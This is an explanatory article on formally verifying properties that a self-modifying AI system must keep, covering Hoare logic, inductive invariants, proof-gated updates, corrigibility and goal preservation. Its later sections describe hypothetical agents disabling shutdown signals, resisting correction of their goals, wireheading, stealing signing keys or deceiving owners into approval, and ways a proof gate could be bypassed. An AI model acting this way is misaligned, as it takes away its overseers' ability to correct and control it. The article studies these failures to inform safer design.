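# Formal verification of properties that a self-modifying AI system must keep

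## Programs, properties and proofs, and the argument from one version to the next

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a computer program behaves as a written description requires. Engineers use it where a fault would do serious damage, such as in operating-system kernels and cryptographic code. The program being verified usually stays fixed, but a self-modifying program can change its own code or build its replacement, and a proof about the original code does not cover the new code. One proposed remedy is to let a change take effect only after a machine has checked a proof that the changed program still has some chosen property. If every change meets this condition, the property should survive all of them, but this depends on several assumptions, some mathematical and some about the physical world.

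### What a proof about a program establishes

A property here is a statement about a program's behaviour, written in a formal language, that is either true or false of the program. For example, "the output list is in ascending order" becomes a property of a sorting program once someone writes it in logical symbols. Someone would have to define helpfulness before "the program is helpful" could become a property. The specification is the full set of properties that people require of the program, and it can be too weak even if it contains no mistakes. For example, a routine that always returns an empty list meets a specification for sorting that only requires the output to be in ascending order.

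Computer scientists divide properties into two main kinds. A safety property has the form "this never happens", for example that the program never writes outside its own memory, or that the robot arm never moves while the guard is open. A safety property fails at a definite moment, and a record of the run up to that moment is enough to show the failure. A liveness property has the form "this eventually happens", for example that every request gets a reply. No finite record can refute it, because the reply might still come. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, and a program that does nothing has most of the safety properties people would think to specify.

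The usual notation for properties of a piece of code comes from a paper that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, follow the idea back to a talk of 1949, in which Alan Turing proposed that the programmer supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually". A Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, means that if the assertion P is true before the program S starts, then the assertion Q is true when S finishes. Hoare's own first example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with every variable ranging over the whole numbers from zero up:

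```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do  r := r − y;  q := 1 + q  od
```

At the end, q should be the quotient and r the remainder, which means x = r + y·q and r < y. There is no precondition, so P is "true".

The proof needs a rule for assignments, which works backwards. For an assertion to hold after `q := 0`, the same assertion with 0 in place of q must hold before it. So for the equation x = r + y·q to hold after the second line, x = r + y·0 must hold after the first. Substituting x for r gives x = x + y·0, which must hold before the first line and always does, by arithmetic. The equation therefore holds when the loop begins, whatever x and y are.

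Suppose the equation holds at the start of a pass through the loop, and that y ≤ r, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. We work backwards through the two assignments, replacing q with 1 + q and then r with r − y. The equation becomes x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q), which multiplies out to the original x = r + y·q, so each pass leaves the equation true. An assertion that is true at the start and after every step is called an invariant. The loop stops when its test y ≤ r fails, so r < y at that point, and both halves of the claim hold. Hoare's fully formal version takes twelve lines, and only finding the equation x = r + y·q requires thought.

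If y is zero, the loop in the example subtracts zero forever and never stops. The triple is still true, because it only covers what holds if the program finishes. Termination is a liveness property and needs a separate proof. As Turing described in 1949, one can prove it by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. Here r is such a quantity if y is greater than zero, so the program needs that precondition to guarantee that it stops.

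The same small program shows how testing differs from proof. With inputs of 64 bits each, there are 2^128 pairs of x and y, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, so testers try a few thousand and hope that the rest behave similarly. The proof covers every pair at once because it treats x and y as variables rather than particular numbers. But it establishes only the property stated in the triple. A tester who tried y = 0 would notice the fault within seconds, while the triple can be proved even though the fault is there. Testing is further limited for self-modifying programs because nobody can run the code of a version that does not exist yet.

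Proofs of this kind about programs of realistic size are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant is software in which a person or another program writes a proof in a formal language and has it checked. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are among the best known. The most important part of a proof assistant is the checker, which tests whether each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. Checking takes no insight, and the checker can be small. Some have fewer than a thousand lines of core code.

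Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that a program that generates all proofs in order of size until it reaches the right one needs time exponential in the size of the proof. If ten moves are possible at each step, a fifty-step proof is one of 10^50 candidates, but the checker has to examine only its fifty steps. Mathematicians and good search programs do far better than blind enumeration, but a large gap in difficulty remains, and this gap makes the proposal attractive. Whoever wants the change has to find the proof and send it with the code, and the receiver only has to check it and need not trust the sender. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. In principle, the sender could be an AI system far more capable than anything on the receiving side.

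### Five premises and a conclusion

A version is the program as it stands between two changes, and its successor is the program that replaces it. The update rule is the part of a version that determines whether a proposed change takes effect.

1. The written property expresses what people care about.
2. The first version has the property.
3. No change takes effect without an accepted proof that the successor has the property and will accept changes in the same way.
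4. The checker is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts a proof of is true in the model, and it stays intact.
5. The model used in the proof matches the real machine and the world around it.

Therefore every version has the property, and with it the thing that people care about.

The reasoning is the same as for the division loop, with a change of version in place of a pass through the loop. Suppose that the current version has the property and a strict update rule, one that accepts no change without the proof that premise 3 describes. If a proposed change does not take effect, there is nothing to show. If it does, the checker has accepted a proof that the successor also has the property and a strict update rule. Since the checker is sound, this is true in the model, and since the model matches the machine, it is true of the machine. The same step then applies to each later change. The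 first version has the property by premise 2 and the strict update rule by premise 3, so every later version has both, and the argument does not require knowing what those versions will look like.

Premise 3 also requires each successor to accept changes in the same way. Without this requirement, a gate that demands only a proof of the property could admit a successor that keeps the property for as long as it runs but has an update rule that accepts anything. The version after that could then violate the property. Each change must therefore preserve both the property and the rule that protects it. The induction above is made from outside the system and assumes that the checker is sound. A system that tries to reach the same conclusion about its successor from within its own logic meets the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

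The argument works better for safety properties than for liveness properties. Any breach of a safety property would have to happen while some version was running, and that version came with a proof that it commits no such breach. A liveness property can fail even if every version has a valid proof. Each version might be proved to answer every request if left running, yet hand over to its successor before answering, so the system could put off its work forever. The natural fix is to add a deadline. "Every request gets a reply within ten seconds" is a safety property, because a clock and a record of the run can show that it failed, and the argument applies to it as long as a handover does not pause or reset the clock.

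Only some of the argument's premises are mathematical. The claims that the first version has the property and that its update rule demands a proof are mathematical claims about its code. The claim that no change reaches the machine by another route, such as through an engineer with access to the disk, concerns physical security and the people on site. The premise about the checker is partly mathematical, since its soundness depends on a logic and a small program, but keeping it intact is a matter of engineering and security. The first premise, that the written property expresses what people care about, can be neither proved as a theorem nor checked by ordinary measurement, because it compares a formula with human wishes that nobody has written down anywhere else.

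Whether the model matches the machine is always an empirical question. That question covers a lot in Schmidhuber's paper, where the axioms describe the machine's hardware, how its environment responds, and what counts as reward. Under one sample axiom, for a 64-bit processor, the instruction pointer increases by exactly one each cycle unless it overflows or a jump is due. He notes that any abstract hardware model can be axiomatised like this. But a stray particle can flip a bit in a real chip and make it violate the axiom, and proofs that rely on the axiom then no longer guarantee anything about that chip.

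Nearly all software relies on tests, but a long chain of self-modifications gives a test-based gate many chances to err. Suppose such a gate judges each change correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no mistake in a thousand changes is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and one wrongly accepted change may be enough to lose the update rule and the protection it gives later versions. If the checker is sound and the model is right, a proof-based gate avoids this accumulation of errors, and the thousandth change is as safe as the first. If the checker has a flaw, however, every version can exploit it, and a system that searches hard for changes the checker will accept is rather likely to find it.

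### From a thought experiment to a software practice

Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine, was an early and fully worked-out version of the idea. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running that code now yields more expected utility than leaving the machine alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber's aim was optimal performance, and the preservation of a property follows indirectly from how he defined utility. Utility counts expected reward over the machine's whole remaining life, so a rewrite has to be good by the present utility function even after allowing for all the later rewrites it might lead to. Schmidhuber openly accepted that the machine must pass over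 any improvement it cannot prove to be one.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) asked what advanced AI systems would tend to do unless their designers took steps against it, and he imposed no requirement of proof. Among other things, he argued that they would try to improve themselves and protect their goals. A system built to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it had a different goal. If this is right, such a system has its own reasons for wanting something like premise 3. This is limited reassurance, since the system would protect whatever goals it had, well specified or not. It could also want to keep a goal without knowing how to make sure that a more capable successor will keep it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, turned this into a problem in mathematical logic,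 with agents that approve successors by proof, and named the Löbian obstacle.

All of these authors were writing about machines that did not exist, but AI companies have since moved some way towards them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing puts the figure at over 90% for September, though Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the document does not define a "contribution" and that the number rests on internal records. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of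 Its New Code* (2026).

This still falls short of a program that rewrites itself. Anthropic states that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and people there still decide most of what is worth doing. Much of the difference between one Claude model and the next also lies in numerical weights, which training produces and nobody writes line by line. Even so, one version now does a good part of the work on the next, and there has to be some way to decide which of its changes to accept.

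Anthropic relies on both engineers and an automated reviewer, a Claude model that reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective check, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but it falls far short of ensuring that every merged change has the required property. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. In its prospectus, as quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company says it does not foresee being able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. A proof checker would take over some of the reading with very little effort per change, but only for properties that somebody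 has managed to write down.

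## Invariants of a program that rewrites itself

A proof by induction over versions needs a property that, if it holds for one version, must also hold for the next. A property can be true of every version so far and still be too weak to guarantee this. The same problem arises in programs that never change, where it is easier to see.

### Invariant and inductive invariant

For example, an agent might buy things for its owner and be allowed to spend at most 100 units in total. Its program keeps two whole numbers, `spent`, which starts at 0, and `left`, which starts at 100. It buys an item of price p only if p ≤ `left`, and then adds p to `spent` and subtracts p from `left`. A state is a pair of values for the two numbers, and a step is one purchase.

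The condition `spent ≤ 100` is an invariant here because it is true at the start and after every purchase the agent can make. But a step-by-step proof fails if it assumes only that `spent ≤ 100` in the current state. Under that assumption, `spent` could be 90 and `left` could be 50, so an item costing 50 would pass the test and raise `spent` to 140. The agent never reaches this state, but `spent ≤ 100` alone does not rule it out.

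An invariant is inductive if its being true now is enough to prove that it will be true after the next step. For the agent, "`spent + left = 100`, and `left` is not negative" is inductive. A purchase moves `p` from `left` to `spent`, so the sum stays the same, and the test `p ≤ left` keeps `left` from going below zero. This statement also implies `spent ≤ 100`, which is the property we wanted to prove. Logicians call it strengthening when they prove a stronger statement because the original one is not inductive.

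Let I be the set of starting states and write s → s′ for a step. A property P is an invariant if every state that the program can reach from I has P. It is inductive if every state in I has P and, for every state s with P, reachable or not, s → s′ implies that s′ has P too. An inductive property is always an invariant, but an invariant may not be inductive, as the state (90, 50) shows. The set of all reachable states is always an inductive invariant, because it contains I and no step leads out of it. The agent has only 101 reachable states, so a computer could list them. For most real programs the list is far too long, so someone has to find a formula for an inductive invariant instead.

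### The spending cap from one version to the next

Suppose the agent can also install patches, so that replacing one version with another is a step too. Version 1 obeys the cap and installs a patch only with a checked proof that the patched version obeys the cap. Someone proposes version 2, which handles purchases faster and, to save time, no longer checks patches. Version 2 obeys the cap and the proof is correct, so version 1 installs it. Version 2 then installs version 3 without checking it, even though a mistake in version 3's discount calculation lets spending reach 150.

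The checker made no mistake. Versions 1 and 2 both obey the cap, and if nobody had written version 3, "obeys the cap" would have been an invariant of the whole history. The property is still not inductive, because the fact that version 2 obeys the cap gives no reason to expect that its replacement will. In the fixed program, the agent could never reach the state that blocked the proof. Here that state is version 2, which is reachable, so the weakness is in the system as well as in the proof.

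Premise 3 excludes version 2, because it also requires a proof that the successor will accept changes in the same way. Strengthening the property to match gives "obeys the cap, and installs only versions proved to have this same property". This definition refers to itself, so it can fail to determine whether a version has the property. Leaving proofs aside, suppose a version obeys the cap and its only possible successor is an exact copy of itself. The definition is satisfied whether we assume that both have the property or that both lack it. A proof checker needs a definite formula, and "this same property" does not supply one.

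A fixed text for the update rule removes the circle. Let U be that text, a particular string of bytes at a known place in every version. A version w now qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- w obeys the cap;
- the update-rule section of w consists of exactly the bytes U;
- nothing in w outside that section can change program code.

When U receives a candidate, it checks a proof that the candidate obeys the cap and does not modify program code. It also checks that the candidate's update-rule section matches U's own bytes. U can read those bytes from memory, so it does not have to contain a copy of itself. None of the three conditions refers to later versions, so each has a definite meaning.

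If the checker is sound, the combined property is inductive. Suppose version v has it and w replaces v. Nothing in v outside U can change code, so U must have installed w. The byte comparison therefore succeeded, and the checker accepted a proof of the other two conditions, so they are true of w. Version 2 fails the byte comparison, so version 3 is never installed. Like the earlier induction, this reasoning takes place outside the system, where Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. It leaves open where U should be physically stored so that nobody can overwrite it.

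The byte comparison prevents U from ever changing, even to allow a faster checker that accepts the same proofs. A weaker condition would replace the comparison with a proof that the candidate's rule accepts nothing that the original U would reject. This condition is still well defined because U remains a fixed text, and the induction holds because U would have accepted anything that a later rule accepts. Rules can then become faster or stricter over time, but never more permissive. If U turns out to be too strict, and rejects good patches because its logic cannot prove them good, somebody outside the system has to change it.

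"Obeys the cap" has to refer to total spending since version 1 began. If each new version set `left` back to 100 when it took over, each would spend at most 100 units, but ten versions could spend 1,000 between them. An invariant for a self-modifying system therefore has to cover its data as well as its code. In this example, the handover must pass on `spent` and `left` unchanged, and each new version must start from a state where `spent + left = 100`.

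### Code as bytes in memory

The condition that nothing outside U can change program code can fail on a typical processor, which stores the program as bytes in the same memory as the data. Any instruction that writes to memory might overwrite another instruction. Ordinary program logics take the condition for granted. In a Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, the assertions P and Q describe the state, and the program S is a fixed text that is not part of that state.

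Touili and Ye (2019), in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code*, give a small example with made-up one-byte addresses. The program has the bytes `ff 09` at address 2, where `ff` means "push", so the instruction puts the number 9 on the stack. Another instruction, `mov 0x2 0xc`, writes the byte `0c` to address 2. Since `0c` means "jump", the bytes there are now `0c 09`, a jump to address 9, which holds a call to CopyFileA, a Windows function that copies files. An analyst who reads the program as it was originally stored will wrongly conclude that it can never make this call.

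In 2007 Cai, Shao and Vaynberg published a logic for self-modifying programs in *Certified Self-Modifying Code*. They dropped the assumption that code is fixed and treated instructions like any other data structure in memory, so an assertion about the state can also specify which instructions are stored where. Every assertion might then have to describe the entire program, which would make proofs unmanageable, so they built on separation logic. In separation logic, P * R means that memory splits into two parts with no address in common, one described by P and the other by R. If a piece of code needs only the part described by P and turns it into Q, then it turns P * R into Q * R for any R. A proof about that piece can therefore ignore the rest of memory, including the code stored there.

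When the method is applied to Touili and Ye's example, the proof about the `mov` instruction has the precondition that the `mov` bytes are at their own address and `ff 09` is at address 2. Its postcondition is that address 2 holds `0c 09` and the `mov` bytes are unchanged. Address 2 has two specifications. If it holds `ff 09`, execution pushes 9 and continues to the next instruction, and if it holds `0c 09`, execution jumps to address 9. Applying either specification requires first establishing which bytes are at address 2. After the write, only the precondition with `0c 09` holds, so any proof about the program has to deal with the jump and the call to CopyFileA.

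Cai, Shao and Vaynberg proved their logic sound in the Coq proof assistant, since renamed Rocq, and used it to certify a series of programs that run on ordinary x86 hardware or a simulated MIPS processor. The proofs take manual work, and Touili and Ye object that someone has to annotate each program with its invariants. In the example, the annotations must state, for each entry point, which bytes are at address 2 and what else must hold when execution arrives. This is easy for two bytes, but the annotations for a program that generates code while it runs would presumably have to describe everything it might generate.

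Later work has automated some of this. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser, proved correct in Coq, that extracts memory-safety properties from binary code without annotations. Its developers ran it on several of the 2007 examples. Memory safety is a narrower goal than an arbitrary property such as the spending cap. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen proved the correctness of a program that writes machine code and then runs it. His model of the processor includes the instruction cache, a store of recently fetched instructions. The cache matters because a processor may keep executing its old copy of an instruction after the bytes in memory have changed, so the contents of memory alone do not determine which program is running.

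Today's largest proofs in this style concern code that does not modify itself. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed et al., 2025) describes the logic used to verify s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic routines for cryptography. The proofs establish 1,013 properties of 615 routines and run to 860,000 lines, about 1,400 per routine. The logic supports self-modifying code, though the library may not need this. Each triple has a frame condition listing the registers, flags and parts of memory that may differ between the start and the end.

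A frame condition that leaves out the addresses of U is slightly weaker than the third condition on the spending agent, which requires U to stay unchanged at every step. The frame condition compares only the start of a run with the end, so a version could overwrite U, install something else while U is changed, and then restore the old bytes without violating the frame condition.

In this line of work, the closest case to replacing a running version is a hot patcher, a program that changes parts of another program without stopping it. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a Rocq-based tool for analysing binaries to handle code that rewrites even parts of single instructions. Buzzetti calls it the first machine-checked approach to proving arbitrary properties of real code of this kind with a small trusted base. The work is a student poster from June 2026, with a detailed proof for a toy program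 and only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher.

### Automatic checking when all the changes are known

Model checking does not require the annotations. Given a model of the program and a formula, a model checker automatically checks the formula against everything the model can do. Touili and Ye write their formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, LTL can express "spending is always at most 100".

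Their model is a pushdown system, a machine with finitely many control points and a stack that can grow without limit. Antivirus software looks for calls to operating-system functions, so malware writers replace a call with pushes and jumps that have the same effect. The model includes the stack because an analysis that ignores it misses these replacements. The model also has modifying rules, each of which moves the machine from one control point to another, deletes one rule from the current set and inserts a different one. In the example above, the `mov` instruction becomes a modifying rule that deletes "at 2, push 9" and inserts "at 2, jump to 9".

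The main restriction is that every rule, including those not yet active, must be on a finite list before the analysis begins. The program can switch instructions on and off but cannot create new ones. One could then translate the system into an ordinary pushdown system by treating each possible set of active rules as a separate mode, but the number of modes grows exponentially with the number of rules, and thirty rules allow up to about a billion modes. Touili and Ye's algorithm works on the self-modifying system directly. On some randomly generated examples, it took a few seconds where the translation could take more than 20 days.

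They also ran their tool on 892 samples of self-modifying malware, and it detected several that products such as BitDefender, Avast and Symantec had missed. This is good evidence that the tool finds bad behaviour, but weaker evidence that a program is safe when the tool finds nothing, because the model comes from a disassembler called Jakstab, and the analysis depends on Jakstab correctly working out the possible contents of registers and memory. *LTL Model Checking of Concurrent Self Modifying Code*, by Touili and Zhangeldinov, extends the approach to programs that start further processes, each of which can change its own rules.

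A model checker could in principle find the spending agent's route from version 1 through version 2 to the breach without anyone devising a stronger invariant, but only if all three versions were listed in advance. Nobody can list in advance the successors that a capable AI system writes as it runs, so verifying such a system requires a property that holds for any acceptable successor.

### Standing invariants over six releases

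*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an attempt to keep a fixed set of invariants while a system, Antahkarana, grows. Antahkarana is a software layer around language models that decides which of their proposed actions take effect. A component called the control ring rates each proposal and, if it approves, issues a token, which is a signed permission to perform that action once. The parts that act on the outside world accept nothing without a token.

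The main invariant, INV-1, is that no action goes ahead without a matching, unexpired token that the ring issued in the same cycle. INV-4 is that a process takes no action in any cycle after a supervisor has paused or killed it, and INV-5 is that nobody can use a token twice. Soni built a small model of the cycles, verdicts, tokens and supervisor commands, and had a program visit every state the model can reach. All three invariants hold in each of the 291 states. To show that the program can detect breaches, Soni also gave it three deliberately broken models, and it found the breaches in 4, 8 and 5 steps.

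After the original system Soni made six further releases, five of which brought new groups of invariants. The evidence varies a good deal from one claim to another:

| Claim | Method | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| INV-1, INV-4 and INV-5 | every reachable state of a model | 291 states |
| Rules for stored memories | every reachable state of a model | 273 states |
| Rules for an agent that uses tools | every reachable state of a model | 273 states |
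| Rules for running many agents | every case in bounded grids | 148 states |
| Rules for adopting a self-improvement | every input to the acceptance gate | 72 inputs |
| Learned material stays with its owner | every release scenario | 8 scenarios |
| Rules for confidence and abstention | tests on sampled inputs | no full enumeration |
| The code behaves like the model | replay of synthetic execution records | 1,000,000 accepted |
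| Planted instructions cause no real action | attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model | 432 of 432 blocked |
| Self-improvement raises accuracy | one run with a small model | from 20% to 70% |

Soni reports that INV-1 to INV-6 were machine-checked and held at every release. The description of the enumeration covers only INV-1, INV-4 and INV-5, although the results table lists all six against the same 291 states. One of the system's six standing rules is that developers write a feature's acceptance tests before the feature itself. This rule concerns the order in which people work, so a search through the states of a running program could not confirm it.

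Soni re-ran the checker at each release, and it passed every time. How much this shows depends on whether the model changed between releases, because the checker gives the same answer for an unchanged model even if the code has changed. Replaying execution records through the model links it to the code, as do monitors that sample the live system. A release fails if the model rejects a record. Soni says that these checks narrow the gap between model and code but don't close it, and that the preservation result is empirical.

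The system changes itself under a rule similar to the stricter-only rule for the spending agent. In the simpler form, the self-improving part can propose changes only to policy rules, in a notation that cannot refer to the components that judge the proposals. A change that tightens the policy can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, while one that loosens it needs a person's approval. In one demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. A later form lets the system improve its own capabilities, under the acceptance rules that Soni checked on 72 inputs. In the accuracy run, the gate also rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate.

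None of these enumerations is an inductive proof that covers systems of every size. The list of 291 states is an inductive invariant of the small model, as explained earlier, but it does not carry over to a model with more processes or a longer run. Soni lists inductive verification as future work. Every figure comes from Soni's own test suite. The model also leaves out the learned component that scores each proposal for novelty and risk. If that component gives a harmful purchase a low score, the ring can issue a valid token and the purchase can go ahead without violating INV-1.

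## Writing a value down as a property to be proved

Even a flawless proof of Soni's main invariant would not rule out harm, because the invariant refers only to tokens. Premise 1 requires the written property to express what people care about. A "value-preserving" change might preserve the text of a goal, the behaviour that the goal produces, certain limits on action, or what people actually want. A change can preserve any one of these and destroy the others.

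### Four meanings of "value-preserving"

The easiest property to state formally is that the text of a goal stays the same. If G is the file that contains the goal, the goal section of every version must consist of exactly the bytes G. Checking this takes the same byte comparison that protected the update rule U, and needs no proof. But a goal affects what a program does only through the code that reads it and the data the program receives. A successor could keep G on disk and never open it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention a subtler case, in which an agent's goal is to maximise the reward that a chess program reports. If the agent alters the chess program to report a high reward after every move, the goal text is intact but the agent no longer has a reason to play well.

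One candidate property is that the successor w always acts as the current version v would. Let a history h be everything the program has received and done so far, and let v(h) be the next action of version v. The property is then w(h) = v(h) for every h. Verified compilers come with theorems of roughly this form. The property rules out every change that would lead to better decisions. It allows only savings in time and memory, and even those can do damage. Suppose the spending agent announces each purchase, takes ten seconds to process it, and then pays, and its owner relies on that delay to cancel mistakes. A successor that takes only a millisecond would respond to a cancellation exactly as before, but the owner could no longer cancel in time.

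Limits on action include "`spent` is at most 100", "the program opens no file outside this folder", "the program halts when a shutdown request arrives", and contracts on a language model's output. These limits fail when the program reaches the unwanted result by a route that the formula does not mention. For example, the spending agent could order goods worth 5,000 units on credit, and `spent` would stay at zero until the bill came.

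It is hard to write a shutdown property that an agent cannot satisfy while defeating its purpose. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a small grid in which an agent has to reach a target tile. Its path crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, its best plan is to detour to the button. The agent then satisfies "halts when a request arrives" because no request arrives. If the designers reward it for accepting requests, its best plan is to loop back and trigger some. The designers could also forbid the button on a small grid, but Hudson argues that in a larger world nobody can list every way to stop a signal, and the agent may notice ways that people missed.

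Researchers do not agree on which clauses the property should contain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015. One forbids the agent to seek its own shutdown, and another requires any successor it builds to respect shutdown commands too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests but keeps the ban on trying to prevent them, relative to specified circumstances C. An agent that realises its plan would cause a catastrophe and asks its operators to switch it off therefore violates the older list but satisfies the newer formula. Proving either formula would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what people should want from the agent.

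What people actually want is the hardest of the four to write down. One candidate is "the owner would approve of every action if asked", but an agent can satisfy it by describing its actions misleadingly. Hudson gives a similar example of a badly specified goal, in which optimising for user approval made language models overly sycophantic. One could add that the owner must be fully informed, but defining "fully informed" in logical symbols looks no easier than the original task.

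### When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument about goal preservation into a theorem. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. The agent may instead replace its utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). They deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities by letting it make any modification at any time, because a guarantee for such an agent also covers agents with fewer options.

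Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future:

- a hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then;
- an ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would go on choosing the actions;
- a realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts its later actions from the policy it would really have.

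Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in the text interface: a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.5 per step and careless play earns 0.1. The hedonistic agent values the command at 10 and good play at 5, so it enters the command. The ignorant agent predicts 5 either way and might or might not enter it. The realistic agent predicts that entering the command would earn 0.5 for the current step and 0.1 for each later step, for a discounted total of 1.4, so it keeps playing chess.

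The main theorem concerns realistic agents. Write Q(h, a) for the total that the agent expects, by its original utility function, if it takes action a after history h. If the first policy π₁ is optimal, then after every history h that the agent actually reaches,

```
Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))
```

where πₜ is the policy in force at step t. A later policy may have a different text and may even choose different actions, but its choices are worth exactly as much by the original standard. The proof is again an induction over versions. Suppose the current policy acts optimally, and consider a successor that would do worse than π₁ after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so it expects strictly less from this successor than from keeping π₁, and does not adopt it. Hibbard had an earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that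 modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that restriction, so an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily is safe too.

This theorem involves no gate or checker, which makes it attractive, but its assumptions are severe. It assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows what each modification would do, that the agent's utility and observations do not depend on the modifications themselves, and that nobody else modifies the agent. Because the theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches, a later policy may act badly in situations the agent had ruled out. The theorem does not apply to the doctored chess program, because the agent in that example changes what it observes but not its utility function. It also measures performance by the first utility function, on the assumption that this function captures what people want.

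Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the assumption that the agent always finds the best action. If its choices can fall short of the best by ε, its loss after t steps of possible self-modification can grow to ε/γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This happens because the agent discounts the future. With γ at 0.9, a loss fifty steps away hardly counts today, so an agent that tolerates a tiny loss now can accept a modification that causes a very large loss later. With ε at 0.01, the bound reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67.

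If the agent instead optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by a small margin ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. All of these figures are worst cases, which Tětek and colleagues chose because a formal guarantee has to cover them. They do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so fast.

### Mistaken goals and authorised changes

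If the original error in a goal was small, preserving the goal by proof keeps the resulting loss small. But it also preserves the error, which is the most serious objection to this approach. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to improve through learning, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

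A proof-based gate can lock in a mistaken value even when no agent resists the correction. Suppose someone typed 100 for the spending cap but meant 10. The gate accepts the patch that lowers the cap, because any version that obeys the lower cap also obeys the higher one. If they meant 1,000, the gate rejects the correction permanently, because the corrected version can spend more than 100 and so cannot be proved to obey the original cap. Hudson gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal: somebody specified it wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or people now want something else. At least one of these seems almost certain to arise over a long series of versions.

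The usual answer is to preserve control over the goal rather than the goal itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment so that it allows authorised changes in human requirements but does not allow the system doing the improving to redefine success unilaterally. A formal version could require that, whenever w replaces v, either w has the same goal as v or the new goal carries a valid signature from the owners. This is a definite formula, and it can be part of an inductive invariant if the protected update rule includes the signature check and the owners' key.

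An agent can satisfy the formula by stealing the signing key or by persuading its owners to sign. Pu and colleagues recommend guarding against theft by keeping final approval, the root of all permissions, and the power to restore old versions outside anything a candidate can modify. They infer this from observed cases of tampering and say its effectiveness still needs testing. Persuasion is harder to exclude because a signature is valid even if the owner was deceived into giving it.

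Hudson instead tries to remove the agent's motive to interfere with updates. He defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates through the designated channels could never change its goal. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by interfering. To construct such a goal, he lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. Whether or not it refuses, each action earns the total reward expected under the original goal from taking that action and refusing updates. Accepting updates adds a small bonus. The agent judges each action only by this immediate reward, so it has no later rewards to protect.

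On the grid, walking straight to the target while refusing requests had the highest value under the original goal. Walking straight while accepting them now has that same value plus the bonus, so it ranks highest. The detour to the button wastes time, and so, presumably, does trying to persuade the owner not to send a request. Hudson proves that the construction gives a corrigible goal whenever the original goal places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it has no reason to avoid doing so. The theorem is about goals, so one would still have to show that a given program has the goal.

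For agents that build further agents, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* bounds the probability of a violation when the learned components have small errors and planning is slightly imperfect. This is weaker than an invariant, which allows no violations, but it is perhaps closer to what anyone could establish about a trained system.

An agent may satisfy the property "accepts every authorised update" and still not be corrected by those updates. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how edits that raise a system's performance can also change the range of hypotheses it can learn. If that range grows without constraint, a limited amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalise to new cases. The system could then take in every example its owners send of what they want, yet behave as before elsewhere.

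### What a specification permits by accident

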